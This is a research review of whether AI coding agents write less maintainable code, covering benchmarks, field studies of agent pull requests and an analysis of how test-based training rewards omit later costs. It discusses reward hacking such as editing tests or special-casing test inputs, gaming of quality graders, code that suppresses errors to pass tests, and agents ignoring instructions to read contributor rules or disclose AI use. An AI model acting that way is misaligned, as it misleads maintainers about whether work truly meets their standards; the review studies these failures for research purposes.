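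None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. That figure is low partly because a checkpoint counts only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the tests for new requirements were counted. The scores are also lower because Orlanski and colleagues left out problems that leading agents could solve in one go. No agent attempted the later checkpoints from clean code, so we can't tell from the pass rates how much of the difficulty came from the agents' earlier decisions.

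To follow the condition of the code itself, Orlanski and colleagues defined two measures, both between 0 and 1. The first, erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function receives a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has four small functions, each with complexity 5 and 25 lines, and one large function with complexity 15 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 25 and the large one has a mass of 150, so erosion is 150 / 250 = 0.6. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code or duplicate other code in the program.

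Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same two branches for each of seven options.

Orlanski and colleagues also took the same measurements in 473 Python repositories. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the repositories and 0.44 in the agents' code, and erosion averaged 0.34 and 0.68 respectively. The agents' figures also grew five to seven times faster per step. The growth comparison is looser, because a checkpoint always adds a feature, while the repositories' steps run between commits sampled from their histories. High verbosity can also be deliberate. For example, Hugging Face's transformers library, one of the most verbose human repositories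 at 0.451, keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

SlopCodeBench gives little evidence that code with high erosion is harder to extend. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with how much the agent spent there (0.167). Lines of code predicted both better (−0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for spending). But longer programs may also belong to later and harder checkpoints, so even these correlations do not show that length caused the higher spending.

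Orlanski and colleagues then tested whether better instructions would stop the decline. An "anti-slop" prompt listed faults to avoid, such as needless checks, heavy nesting and oversized functions. A "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and tidy it. The table compares both with the standard prompt, which asked only for a working program.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
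|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved throughout. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The share of checkpoints passed fell or stayed level, though it might have risen if cleaner code made later changes easier. That does not prove clean code is useless, since an agent told to watch its style may pay less attention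 to getting the program right. The anti-slop prompt also names several faults that the two measures count, so some of the improvement may be better compliance with the measures rather than code that is easier to extend.

Newer models did not always write better-structured code. Erosion fell from 0.73 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose slightly, from 0.70 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

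*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports steadier progress on a benchmark that starts from real projects. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agents an old version of a Python project and the tests from a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent turns the failing tests into a short list of requirements and another implements them. The main score averages the agents' progress across rounds and can give later rounds more weight. Each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones. But most of the 20 models broke something that had worked in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided doing so in more than half.

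Some of that damage comes from the set-up, because Chen and colleagues did not let the programming agent run any tests. The score also depends on both how easy the agent's earlier code is to change and how good the agent is at each round's work, and nobody repeated the later rounds on human code to separate the two. Where agents finished the work, all 20 models scored below the human code on the Maintainability Index, which combines several measures of complexity and size, though 15 scored above it on a checker for surface style. Their patches were also shorter than the human ones, while the programs in SlopCodeBench were bloated. This may be because the agent in SWE-CI was told to make only the necessary changes, whereas in SlopCodeBench it had to invent a whole program.

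### When people do the later work

In all of these experiments, agents make the later changes, but in open-source projects people still make most of them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that humans made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. The share depends on what is counted, but agents still made only 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests within 30 days for code by the agent Devin. Code that is hard for an agent to change may be easy for an experienced developer, or the reverse, so the lack of human developers in these experiments is a serious gap in the evidence.

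*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with people. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. New developers who had not seen the code then extended it without AI. Of the 75 who finished, those who inherited code from AI users took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. Neither this difference (p = 0.56) nor the difference in the quality of the resulting code was statistically significant.

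The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so a large slowdown is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted valid work, and the measured times exclude any who gave up because the code was hard to follow. The first phase took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants that completed or discussed code, and none handed the whole task to an agent. A person had therefore read and steered most of the AI's output before another developer had to change it, which is not true of the code in CodeThread.

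### Ninety days in real projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on whole pull requests written by agents. It covers 37,623 GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the rest. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days and measured, among other things, churn, which is the number of later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most, per 100 lines changed. None of the agents had measurably higher churn than the human contributors.

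The other measure was how often projects reverted (undid) the change. The table shows this alongside each group's merge rate.

| Author | Share merged | Share of merged changes reverted within 90 days | Odds of a revert relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 1.10 |
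| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 1.31 |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% | – |

Only Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would easily explain. Their rates differ from each other much more than the overall agent rate differs from the human one, so Kraishan argues against treating "AI-generated code" as a single category.

Claude Code had by far the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for people, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its code. Churn divides the number of later commits by the number of lines changed, and Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, while the human one changed 52. At those sizes, both churn figures correspond to roughly two and a half to three later commits, so Claude Code's score is low mainly because its pull requests are larger. Raw counts of later commits avoid this problem, and they also show no clear excess for agents.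 Files that Copilot changed had fewer later commits than files that people changed, and files that Codex changed had very slightly more.

Review before merging could produce this result even if agents write code that is harder to maintain. Projects did not merge 57% of Copilot's pull requests and 46% of Devin's. If reviewers kept out the worst code, the rest might well hold up like human code, and the projects would have spent time on review instead of on later repairs. Review is a weaker explanation for the differences between vendors. If stricter selection left better code, Copilot should have the fewest reverts and Codex the most, but Codex has the fewest.

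Task assignment may explain more of those differences, since people may give some agents more of the small, well-specified jobs that rarely need reverting. The projects also differ. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which also supplied 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The revert figures for Codex alone cover 17,756 merged changes, so many of them must come from projects with no human baseline. Codex's low revert rate could reflect easier jobs, or projects that seldom revert anything.

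The 90-day window is short, too. A design that makes a particular change difficult causes no trouble until somebody attempts that change, and many projects will not do so in that time. The measures are also imprecise. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later commits, which misses code that somebody rewrote without calling it a revert. Churn counts new features along with repairs, and it would be very low for a file that everyone avoids because it is hard to understand.

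### Later cost and reviewers' taste

The field study and the experiments conflict less directly than they first seem to, because they measured different things. Kraishan counted how often people changed a file, while Patel and colleagues measured whether a given change succeeded. Code could receive an ordinary number of commits even if each change were a little harder to make, and a 5-point drop in success would be difficult to see in commit counts. The experiments also used unreviewed agent code, whereas the field study followed only code that reviewers had accepted. The evidence therefore suggests that unreviewed agent code makes later changes a little harder for agents, at least with models up to early 2026. It does not show that agent code is generally harder for people to change, or that it is harder to change once it has passed review.

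None of these studies tests whether the patches maintainers refuse are harder to change later. Testing this would require pairs of test-passing patches, one that a maintainer accepted and one that a maintainer refused, with the same later change made to each. CodeThread compares agent code with human code instead, but many agent patches are mergeable, so authorship doesn't show which patches a maintainer would refuse. Reviewers could be right about an individual patch even if agent code in general does no worse than human code.

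Reviewers' objections seem to overlap only partly with the faults that cause problems later. Reviewers often complain about complexity and untidiness, but these did little to predict whether the next change would work. Altered error handling and broken earlier behaviour were stronger predictors, and a reviewer reading mainly for style could miss both. There is some overlap, though. One fault METR's researchers found in the agent's text-slicing function was needless checking of argument types, which is close to the kind of change that predicted failure in CodeThread. Code that is merely long may also take more time and money to work on, even when the work succeeds.

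Refusing a patch can also be right for reasons that none of these measures would detect. A benchmark would detect the extra work caused by the mixed LOG_WARNING patch only if the follow-on task involved redirecting the warnings, and a 90-day study would detect it only if someone in the project redirected them within the 90 days.

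## The case that test-based training leaves out later consequences

The alignment reading blames the quality gap on what training rewards. Its argument has four steps:

1. Developers train coding agents largely on results from the end of each attempt, above all on whether the tests pass.
2. Those results leave out costs that arise later, such as extra work when somebody next changes the code.
3. Training therefore does not favour code that avoids those costs.
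4. The quality gap is the result, so it comes from missing feedback and not from missing skill.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about how companies train their models, which the companies only partly disclose. Step 3 fails if clean code also happens to pass more tests, even though it looks like simple logic. Step 4 needs separate support, because an agent could lack both the feedback and the skill.

### A reward with no term for later cost

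As before, the reward R is 1 for a patch that passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Let C be the cost that the patch causes later, in the same units. The patch's value to the project is then

V = R − E[C],

where E[C] is the expected later cost. Test-based training raises the expected value of R alone. Suppose an agent writes a clean patch with probability q and a messy one otherwise. Clean patches pass with probability a and messy ones with probability b, so

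E[R] = qa + (1 − q)b.

A small increase in q changes the expected reward at a rate of a − b and the expected value at a rate of (a − b) + (m − k), where m is the average value lost later because of a messy attempt and k is the average lost because of a clean one. The training signal leaves out m − k, the benefit of clean code after the tests have run.

When reward depends only on passing tests, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, reinforces clean and messy passing code equally. The model attempts the same task several times, and in a simple version each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and 8 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The algorithm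 applies that advantage to everything the model wrote during the attempt, so it reinforces a redundant branch in a passing patch as much as the line that fixed the bug.

How quality then changes depends on a and b. The table shows results for a hypothetical agent that initially writes clean patches 40% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a clean patch by a/b, as it would if the agent learned to imitate its own passing attempts. The average later cost is 0.05 for a clean attempt and 0.20 for a messy one.

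| Clean code passes | Pass rate, clean / messy | Value per attempt, clean / messy | Share of clean patches after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally often | 50% / 50% | 0.45 / 0.30 | 40% |
| more often | 60% / 50% | 0.55 / 0.30 | 62% |
| less often | 50% / 60% | 0.45 / 0.40 | 21% |

When clean and poor patches pass the tests equally often, code quality stays where earlier training left it. When clean patches pass more often, quality improves as a by-product. When they pass less often, training removes clean code. The project would be better off with clean patches in all three cases.

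The alignment explanation holds only if clean code passes the tests no more often than messy code. If both pass equally often, the tests favor neither, so the explanation also requires that earlier training left the model writing messy code by default.

There are plausible reasons for each case. Simple code may contain fewer bugs. On a long task the agent also has to build on code it wrote earlier, so some of the later consequences occur before the tests run and affect the reward. But code that ignores an error and continues can pass a test it would otherwise have failed by crashing, if the test only requires the program to finish. Different aspects of quality may fall under different cases. Variable names hardly affect the tests, while careless error handling might sometimes help to pass them. In the experiments on follow-on issues, altered error handling was also the feature that best predicted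 later trouble.

### Neglect is different from reward hacking

In reward hacking, the agent gets the reward without doing what the grader is meant to check. It might edit the tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. When an agent neglects later consequences, the patch does what the tests check and correctly passes, but it has a fault that the tests don't cover. If T is 1 when the patch really does the task, hacking means R = 1 and T = 0, while neglect means R = T = 1 with a high C.

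METR's August 2025 study helps to separate the two, because the agent never saw the tests. The researchers also checked the passing patches for code written specially to satisfy the tests and found none. Still, no passing patch they reviewed was mergeable, and all had faults that the tests were not meant to catch.

Hiding the tests rules out cheating on those tests, but it doesn't rule out habits learned in training. If suppressing errors was often rewarded during training, the model may keep doing it where no test rewards it. METR's design cannot detect such a habit.

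The two problems also need different remedies. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, an October 2025 announcement from Cognition, Teo, Jha and colleagues describe "reward hardening", in which experts look for ways to circumvent the graders so that the company can close the loopholes. They report that several rounds significantly reduced false positives. Reward hardening would not help with the LOG_WARNING patch, because even an output test with no loopholes would pass both versions.

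### What developers say they reward

Published training methods mostly fit step 1. According to *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), most recipes for the later stages of training check the model's code by running it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes methods that add other signals, such as structural similarity to a reference solution, but keep the final tests as the main signal. It recommends using preference-based rewards only for secondary goals. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (June 2025), Robeyns and Aitchison wrote that they knew of no earlier work that had combined test results with a reward for code quality.

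Several companies have since described training that goes beyond tests. Teo and colleagues say in their announcement that models rewarded only for verifiable correctness have no incentive to write good code, so they write verbose code with too many try-catch blocks, which intercept errors. This is the core of the alignment reading, but they show no experiment to support it. Cognition's own training for SWE-1.5 added rubrics for code quality and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser. The company called the scale relatively small and expected stronger effects on quality in later models.

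Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with additional rewards for coding style. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company used the same recipe for the next version. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* states that the company trained codex-1, the model behind its 2025 agent, to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* claims that GPT-5-Codex, which the company trained on large refactors and code reviews as well as new features, writes higher-quality code. OpenAI's announcements give the aims of the training but not the reward.

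Step 1 is therefore out of date if it means that developers reward only test results. A weaker version, in which tests dominate and quality has a small part, may still be true, but most companies do not publish how they weight the two. METR also measured the gap in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone who blames it on test-based training has to guess what those models' rewards contained. METR itself offers the link only as a hypothesis, reasoning that models trained against automatic scores should do better on work that can be scored automatically than on work that cannot.

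Step 2 is better supported, because the quality graders these companies describe also score the patch at the end of the attempt. Marking a patch down for duplication relies on a prediction that the duplication will cause problems later, and the reward reflects those problems only as well as the prediction does. Developers could instead measure the problems, for example by having an agent make a follow-on change and basing part of the original reward on whether it succeeds. This would be expensive and noisy. In the experiments, unreviewed agent code lowered the success rate of follow-on changes by only about 5 percentage points. With a success rate near 50%, it takes about 100 follow-on attempts to estimate the rate for a single patch with a standard error of 5 points. Training can average out such noise, but only over a large number of tasks.

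### The same model with and without a quality reward

To find out how training on tests affects code quality, researchers would have to measure the quality of a model's code before and after such training, then repeat the training with a reward for quality added. Two experiments do the second step, training with a quality reward.

The larger comes from the electronics company Xiaomi, where Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, started two training runs from the same version of MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters. One run rewarded only passing the tests. In the other, a second model acted as grader. It compared all the attempts at a task, read the code, ran checks where needed, and ranked the passing patches. It scored each patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with these weights:

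- whether the approach suits the problem (30%);
- whether the changes are in the right places and cover the required behaviour (25%);
- whether the patch changes only what it needs to (20%);
- whether it avoids side effects (15%);
- whether it is consistent with the rest of the code (10%).

The ranking shifts credit among the passing patches but does not affect the failing ones, so a clean patch that fails the tests still gets no credit. Suppose three of six attempts pass, so each passing patch has an advantage of 0.5. The grader's ranking gives them factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4, which average 0.75. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by the patch's factor and divides by the average, which gives 0.67, 0.57 and 0.27. The total is still 1.5, but the best patch now gets two and a half times as much reinforcement as the worst passing one.

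Robeyns and Aitchison worked on a much smaller scale, with three openly available models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 200 synthetic Python problems. Their quality score comes from automatic analysers that look for faults such as unused code, excessive complexity and unsafe handling of data. The score is 1/(1 + W), where W is the sum of the faults, weighted by severity. In the quality-trained runs, this score made up 50% of the reward, test results 30% and correct formatting 20%. The quality score was not part of the reward in the control runs.

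The table gives the comparison's final results, first for training without the quality reward and then with it. The two quality scales are not comparable.

| Model | Quality score | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3.70 / 4.03 (out of 5) | 50.2% / 62.2% of tasks solved |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 / 0.878 (out of 1) | 56.7% / 69.0% of tests passed |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 / 0.894 | 60.1% / 60.9% |
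| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 / 0.864 | 30.5% / 21.7% |

All four models wrote better-quality code when the reward included quality. Three also did better on the tests, which is a little surprising if clean code passes less often. OLMo, the smallest model, wrote cleaner but less correct code.

In the Xiaomi comparison, the run trained on tests alone was already getting worse when Dong and colleagues stopped it at step 28. Its success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, had fallen from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2%, and its attempts had grown longer, with more of them hitting the length limit. The quality scores come from that last step, on a sample of 30 tasks, and seem to include failed attempts, so some of the difference may just reflect more failures. The comparison of passing patches avoids this problem, and the quality-trained model won 69.8% of the time on average. The judge was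 a different model from the training grader and was not told which run a patch came from, but it used the same five criteria.

How the quality judgement enters the reward also matters. In a third run, Dong and colleagues reduced the credit for lower-ranked patches without giving that credit to the better ones. The penalties for failure then outweighed the credit for success, and the average attempt grew from 47,100 tokens (small pieces of text) to 114,100 in 30 training steps. The model solved 56.2% of the DeepSWE tasks at step 28, compared with 62.2% with the full method.

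Higher scores could also mean that a model has learned what the grader rewards. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies and adds new experiments, reports that optimising a single automatic quality signal invites gaming, including models that learn to write trivial code. Kadam's experiments compared training techniques with a simpler method, generating several answers and keeping the best-ranked one. Training clearly did better only on fault counts from the analysers used in training. Robeyns and Aitchison checked for gaming by showing people pairs of programs from the two Qwen runs without saying which was which. Participants preferred the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%), though they might have been responding to visible tidiness, such as type annotations. Nobody in either set of experiments later changed the code.

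Neither paper reports how good the code was before training. The 0.33-point difference between the two Xiaomi runs could mean that training on tests lowered quality, left it unchanged, or raised it less than the other run did. The experiments show that code quality responds to feedback about quality, but they do not show how training on tests alone affects it.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) does include a starting point, but it tracked how precisely agents verify their work, not how maintainable their code is. It trained agents from a shared starting version. Training on correctness alone raised the share of tasks solved from 35.2% to 39.6%, while verification precision rose only from 26.8 to 28.5. When the reward also covered verification, precision reached 38.4. This pattern is expected when an unrewarded property has little effect on passing. *RLPF* (2026) found something similar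 for speed when it compared two rewards using the same model, data and random seed. After training on correctness, 36.6% of the correct programs failed to run faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward included performance. Speed and careful checking are both easier to measure than maintainability, which may respond differently.

Less controlled evidence is mixed. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that more capable models wrote more maintainable code. This could be because clean code passes tests more often, or because companies have begun to reward it. Kadam also cites an analysis by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which a newer model passed more tests but had more severe bugs. Quality can evidently get worse during training, even when the reward includes style. While training Composer 2 with such a reward, Cursor noticed the model starting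 to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, which it gives as an example of why it sometimes added new rewards for behaviour.

So none of these experiments isolates the effect of test-based training on maintainability. Suitable measurements are probably rare, since only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted.

The Xiaomi experiment offers some support for step 4. Its grader ranked only patches the model had written itself, so the training could work only if the model was already producing some better ones. This suggests that the model had at least part of the skill before being rewarded for it. But even in the quality-trained run, only 34.3% of patches reached the grader's top tier, compared with 25.4% in the run trained on tests alone. The model may have needed more of the same training to improve the rest, or it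 may have lacked the necessary skill.

### Mediocre human code and missing context

Language models first learn by predicting existing text, which includes a great deal of mediocre human code. Agents might write poor code because they imitate that code. Some older results fit this explanation. Kadam describes an experiment in which Asare and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming situations where people had once introduced security flaws. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix. Copilot's first version ran on a model trained to predict code, so a reward for passing tests cannot have been the cause.

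The usual reply is that imitation should produce code about as good as what people write, and agents' code looks worse. In the SlopCodeBench comparison with human repositories, for example, agents' code was far more verbose and eroded. This counts against imitation as the whole explanation, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. The repositories contain code that people have reviewed and tidied over the years, while a model's training text also includes tutorials, homework and abandoned projects.

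The model could also have learned to write poor code by imitating people, and the problem could still be an alignment failure. If clean and messy code pass the tests equally often, training on tests preserves whatever habits the model learned from human code. The poor code then comes from imitation, and the reward explains only why later training did not correct it.

The training algorithm could also contribute to poor code for reasons unrelated to later consequences. Kadam cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that GRPO in its original form makes responses longer, especially incorrect ones, though nobody had studied whether this affects code quality. Such a bias would call for a change to the algorithm, because adding later consequences to the reward might not remove it.

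Another explanation is that agents lack information. Maintainers know why a module is written as it is and what they plan to change next, and a model that sees only an issue and a code base may not. METR considered this and judged that none of its 18 issues required private knowledge. The projects hold all their discussions in public and document their code well, and the researchers read every issue to check that it was clear. The agent also failed at things that required no inside knowledge, such as formatting.

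That answers the objection for two large, well-documented projects. Even there, an agent may never open the file that records a convention among 8 million lines of code. Ordinary requests also tend to be less detailed than the issues in benchmarks. In tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' sessions, the median description had 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Yet the median solution changed 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. A better training reward could teach an agent to search more widely or ask a question in such cases, but it could not supply a convention that nobody had written down.

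## Whether agents cannot write better code or do not do so unprompted

A poor patch may come from missing skill (the agent cannot write a better one), missing information (the agent has the skill but does not know what the project wants) or an unapplied standard (the agent has the skill and knows the standard but writes something else).

Poor code is plainly an alignment failure only when the agent knows the relevant standard and does not apply it. An agent that cannot see why the mixed LOG_WARNING version is risky lacks skill, and one that would have written the single call if it had known the maintainer's preference lacks information. In practice, missing information is the hardest of the three causes to identify, because an agent can often look for what it does not know. If the project's contributor guide is in the repository and the agent never opens it, the agent lacks the information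 partly because of its own behaviour.

### Four tests and what they can show

METR expects better elicitation to close much of the quality gap. Researchers can test this in several ways, each of which gives different information about the cause.

| Test | If the patch becomes acceptable | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| State the project's standard | The agent has the skill. It either lacked the standard or was not applying it. | The agent lacks the skill or is still not applying the standard. |
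| Ask the agent to review and revise its own patch | It can find the fault and fix it without help. | It may have missed the fault, or found it and been unable to fix it. |
| Give it a reviewer's comments over several rounds | It can fix the fault once somebody points it out. | Missing skill becomes more likely. |
| Train it briefly on good examples | The skill was probably there already. | The skill may be missing, or the training may have been too short or badly chosen. |

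The wording of the standard matters a good deal. "Write maintainable code" leaves the agent to work out what that means for a warning message, while "send every line of a warning through LOG_WARNING()" tells it what to do. If only the second instruction works, the agent could write the single call but perhaps could not tell that the maintainer would want it. The Codex definition of misalignment requires both abilities. To check for the latter ability, a researcher could ask the model in a separate session which version the maintainer would prefer, and why.

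Revision and feedback have a similar problem because they do more than remind the agent to write good code. A second pass also gives the agent more time, so a fair test would compare the result with that of an agent that spends the same effort on a fresh attempt. A reviewer's comment may contain most of the solution.

A failed test does not prove that a model is unable to do something, because a different prompt or scaffold might succeed, and one success is enough to show ability. The model may also have failed by chance. If it writes the single call in 5% of its attempts, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all miss it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

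### Agents with the project's rules in front of them

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving agents a project's rules for contributors. To build their benchmark, SWE-CC, they used Claude Opus 5 to extract rules from the contributor documentation of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these rules, 823 were mandatory and specific enough for a program to check. For example, the mathematics library SymPy limits the first line of a commit message (the note saved with a change) to 71 characters.

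Dang and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) in two scaffolds on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents also had to package each fix as a pull request. In one condition, the prompt gave the web address of the rules and told the agent to look at them before starting. In the other, the prompt told the agent to read the rules in a local file. There were 8,000 attempts in total.

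The agents followed 57% of the rules that applied to their work when given only the address, and 66% when given the file. Supplying the rules thus removed about a fifth of the violations, but it barely changed the share of issues the agents resolved. The gain in compliance varied by model. In the simpler of the two scaffolds, it was 15.8 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.0 for Kimi K2.5, though Kimi opened the file in only 42.6% of those attempts.

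Agents that had only the address of the rules tried to fetch a page of them in 28.9% of attempts and obtained some of the text in 12.6%. Some fetches failed for technical reasons, such as a scaffold cutting off long output. In the other 71.1% of attempts, the agents lacked the rules because they had not followed an instruction to look for them.

The file's effect also depended on the kind of rule. The table shows the four models' average compliance in OpenHands, the scaffold where agents opened the file more reliably.

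| Kind of rule (number of rules) | With the address | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions (40) | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull-request and release details (57) | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code and quality (35) | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions (37) | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests and test style (160) | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style (163) | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation inside the code and outside it (224) | 62.2% | 62.6% |
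| Specialised changes (107) | 72.8% | 69.3% |

Commit conventions are the clearest case of missing information. Django and Flask are both web frameworks, but Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask forbids one. An agent cannot work out which rule applies from general skill alone, and compliance rose to 90% once the agents had the rules.

The rules on AI-assisted contributions look more like a standard that agents could meet but don't apply. A typical one, from Django, requires contributors to disclose which AI tools they used and what for. Disclosing this takes no programming skill, and agents in OpenHands opened the file containing the rules in 97.5% of attempts, yet they complied with under a third of these rules. This shows that seeing a simple rule is not enough to make these agents follow it, although disclosure has nothing to do with how well the code is written.

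Some of the remaining violations may be lapses or checking errors rather than disregard for the rules. The file for the plotting library matplotlib lists 167 rules, only some of which apply to any one task, and an agent might lose track of the relevant ones while fixing a bug. The checking programs also make mistakes. Two experienced engineers reviewed 150 of the programs and accepted 87.2%, and 64% of all the checks only approximate their rule. Such errors should affect results with and without the file about equally, so the measured gain from the file is more reliable than the measured level of compliance.

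SWE-CC also measures whether agents follow rules more than whether they write maintainable code. Half of the violations in successful attempts were in how the agent worked, such as not running the tests before committing. Only 35 of the rules fall under code and quality, and one of those, from Django, just requires the code to pass a set of automatic checkers. An agent could follow every rule in the file and still write the mixed LOG_WARNING version.

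### What agents write when nobody mentions structure

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that focuses on code structure. It has 21 small C++ projects, each with a task that an agent can do either in a way that suits the existing design or by a shortcut. A solution has to pass ordinary tests and a structural check written for that task. The agents see neither the tests nor the check, and the task description never mentions maintainability, so the benchmark measures what they do by default.

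In one task, a program uses a function called add, and the agent has to make it work for more types of number in three steps: whole numbers, then two kinds of decimal number, then very large whole numbers. Of the 23 configurations tested, 17 copied the function for each type. The structural check wanted a single general definition, which C++ calls a template:

```cpp
// a separate copy for each type
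int    add(int x, int y)       { return x + y; }
float  add(float x, float y)   { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }

// one definition for every type
template <typename Number>
Number add(Number x, Number y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions pass the tests, but only the copies need another edit whenever somebody wants a new type. Missing skill is an unlikely explanation, because introductory C++ courses teach templates of this kind. The need for several types was also visible from the first step, because the program's main file already called add with all four.

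It is less certain that the copies are a fault. The template accepts anything that can be added with a plus sign, including text, and a maintainer might prefer a few explicit copies. The 17 configurations may have been able to write the template but defaulted to copies because nobody had told them to use one. By the Codex definition, they were misaligned only if they could have recognized that the user wanted the template.

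The average configuration solved 36.2% of all the tasks. The best two, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running as agents, each solved 57.1%. These figures understate how often the structure was acceptable, because many solutions failed the ordinary tests or did not compile, and the agents could read the project but not run anything. Of the 239 solutions that passed the ordinary tests, 64 (27%) failed the structural check. Three tasks produced 48 of those 64, so the share depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

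Other results look more like a lack of skill. The configurations solved 53.5% of the tasks with one step but only 20.6% of those with several, where an early design choice affects the later steps. The lowest rate, 4.3%, was for tasks that required avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules, although only two tasks tested this. Five of the 21 tasks were not solved by any configuration. One of these required a new way to enter filters such as "status=open", and the structural check tested for signs that the agent had written a second parser instead of using the existing one.

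A task that every configuration fails might still be solvable with the right instruction, and Zhu and colleagues gave no such instruction. Their results do show that a score can depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 6 tasks when the researchers called the model directly and 12 when it ran as an agent. The two modes differ in several ways, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference, but 6 tasks was clearly not the limit of what either model could do.

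### When the request is for better code

If agents write poor code only because nobody asks for anything better, they should write better code when that is the task. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 188 such tasks, taken from real changes to Python projects. Each task is to improve the code without changing the program's behaviour, for example by adding documentation or simplifying a function. The agents do not see the 92 rules that determine the score.

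The score is the change, in percentage points, in the share of rules the code satisfies. There are 14 rules for logic, on problems such as deeply nested code and functions with too many branches, so satisfying one more adds 7.1 points. The table compares three of the eight configurations with the original developers. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| | Documentation | Error handling | Use of libraries | Style | Logic |
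|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 6.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Aider, an open-source agent, with GPT-4.1 | 8.1 | 2.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Human developers | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

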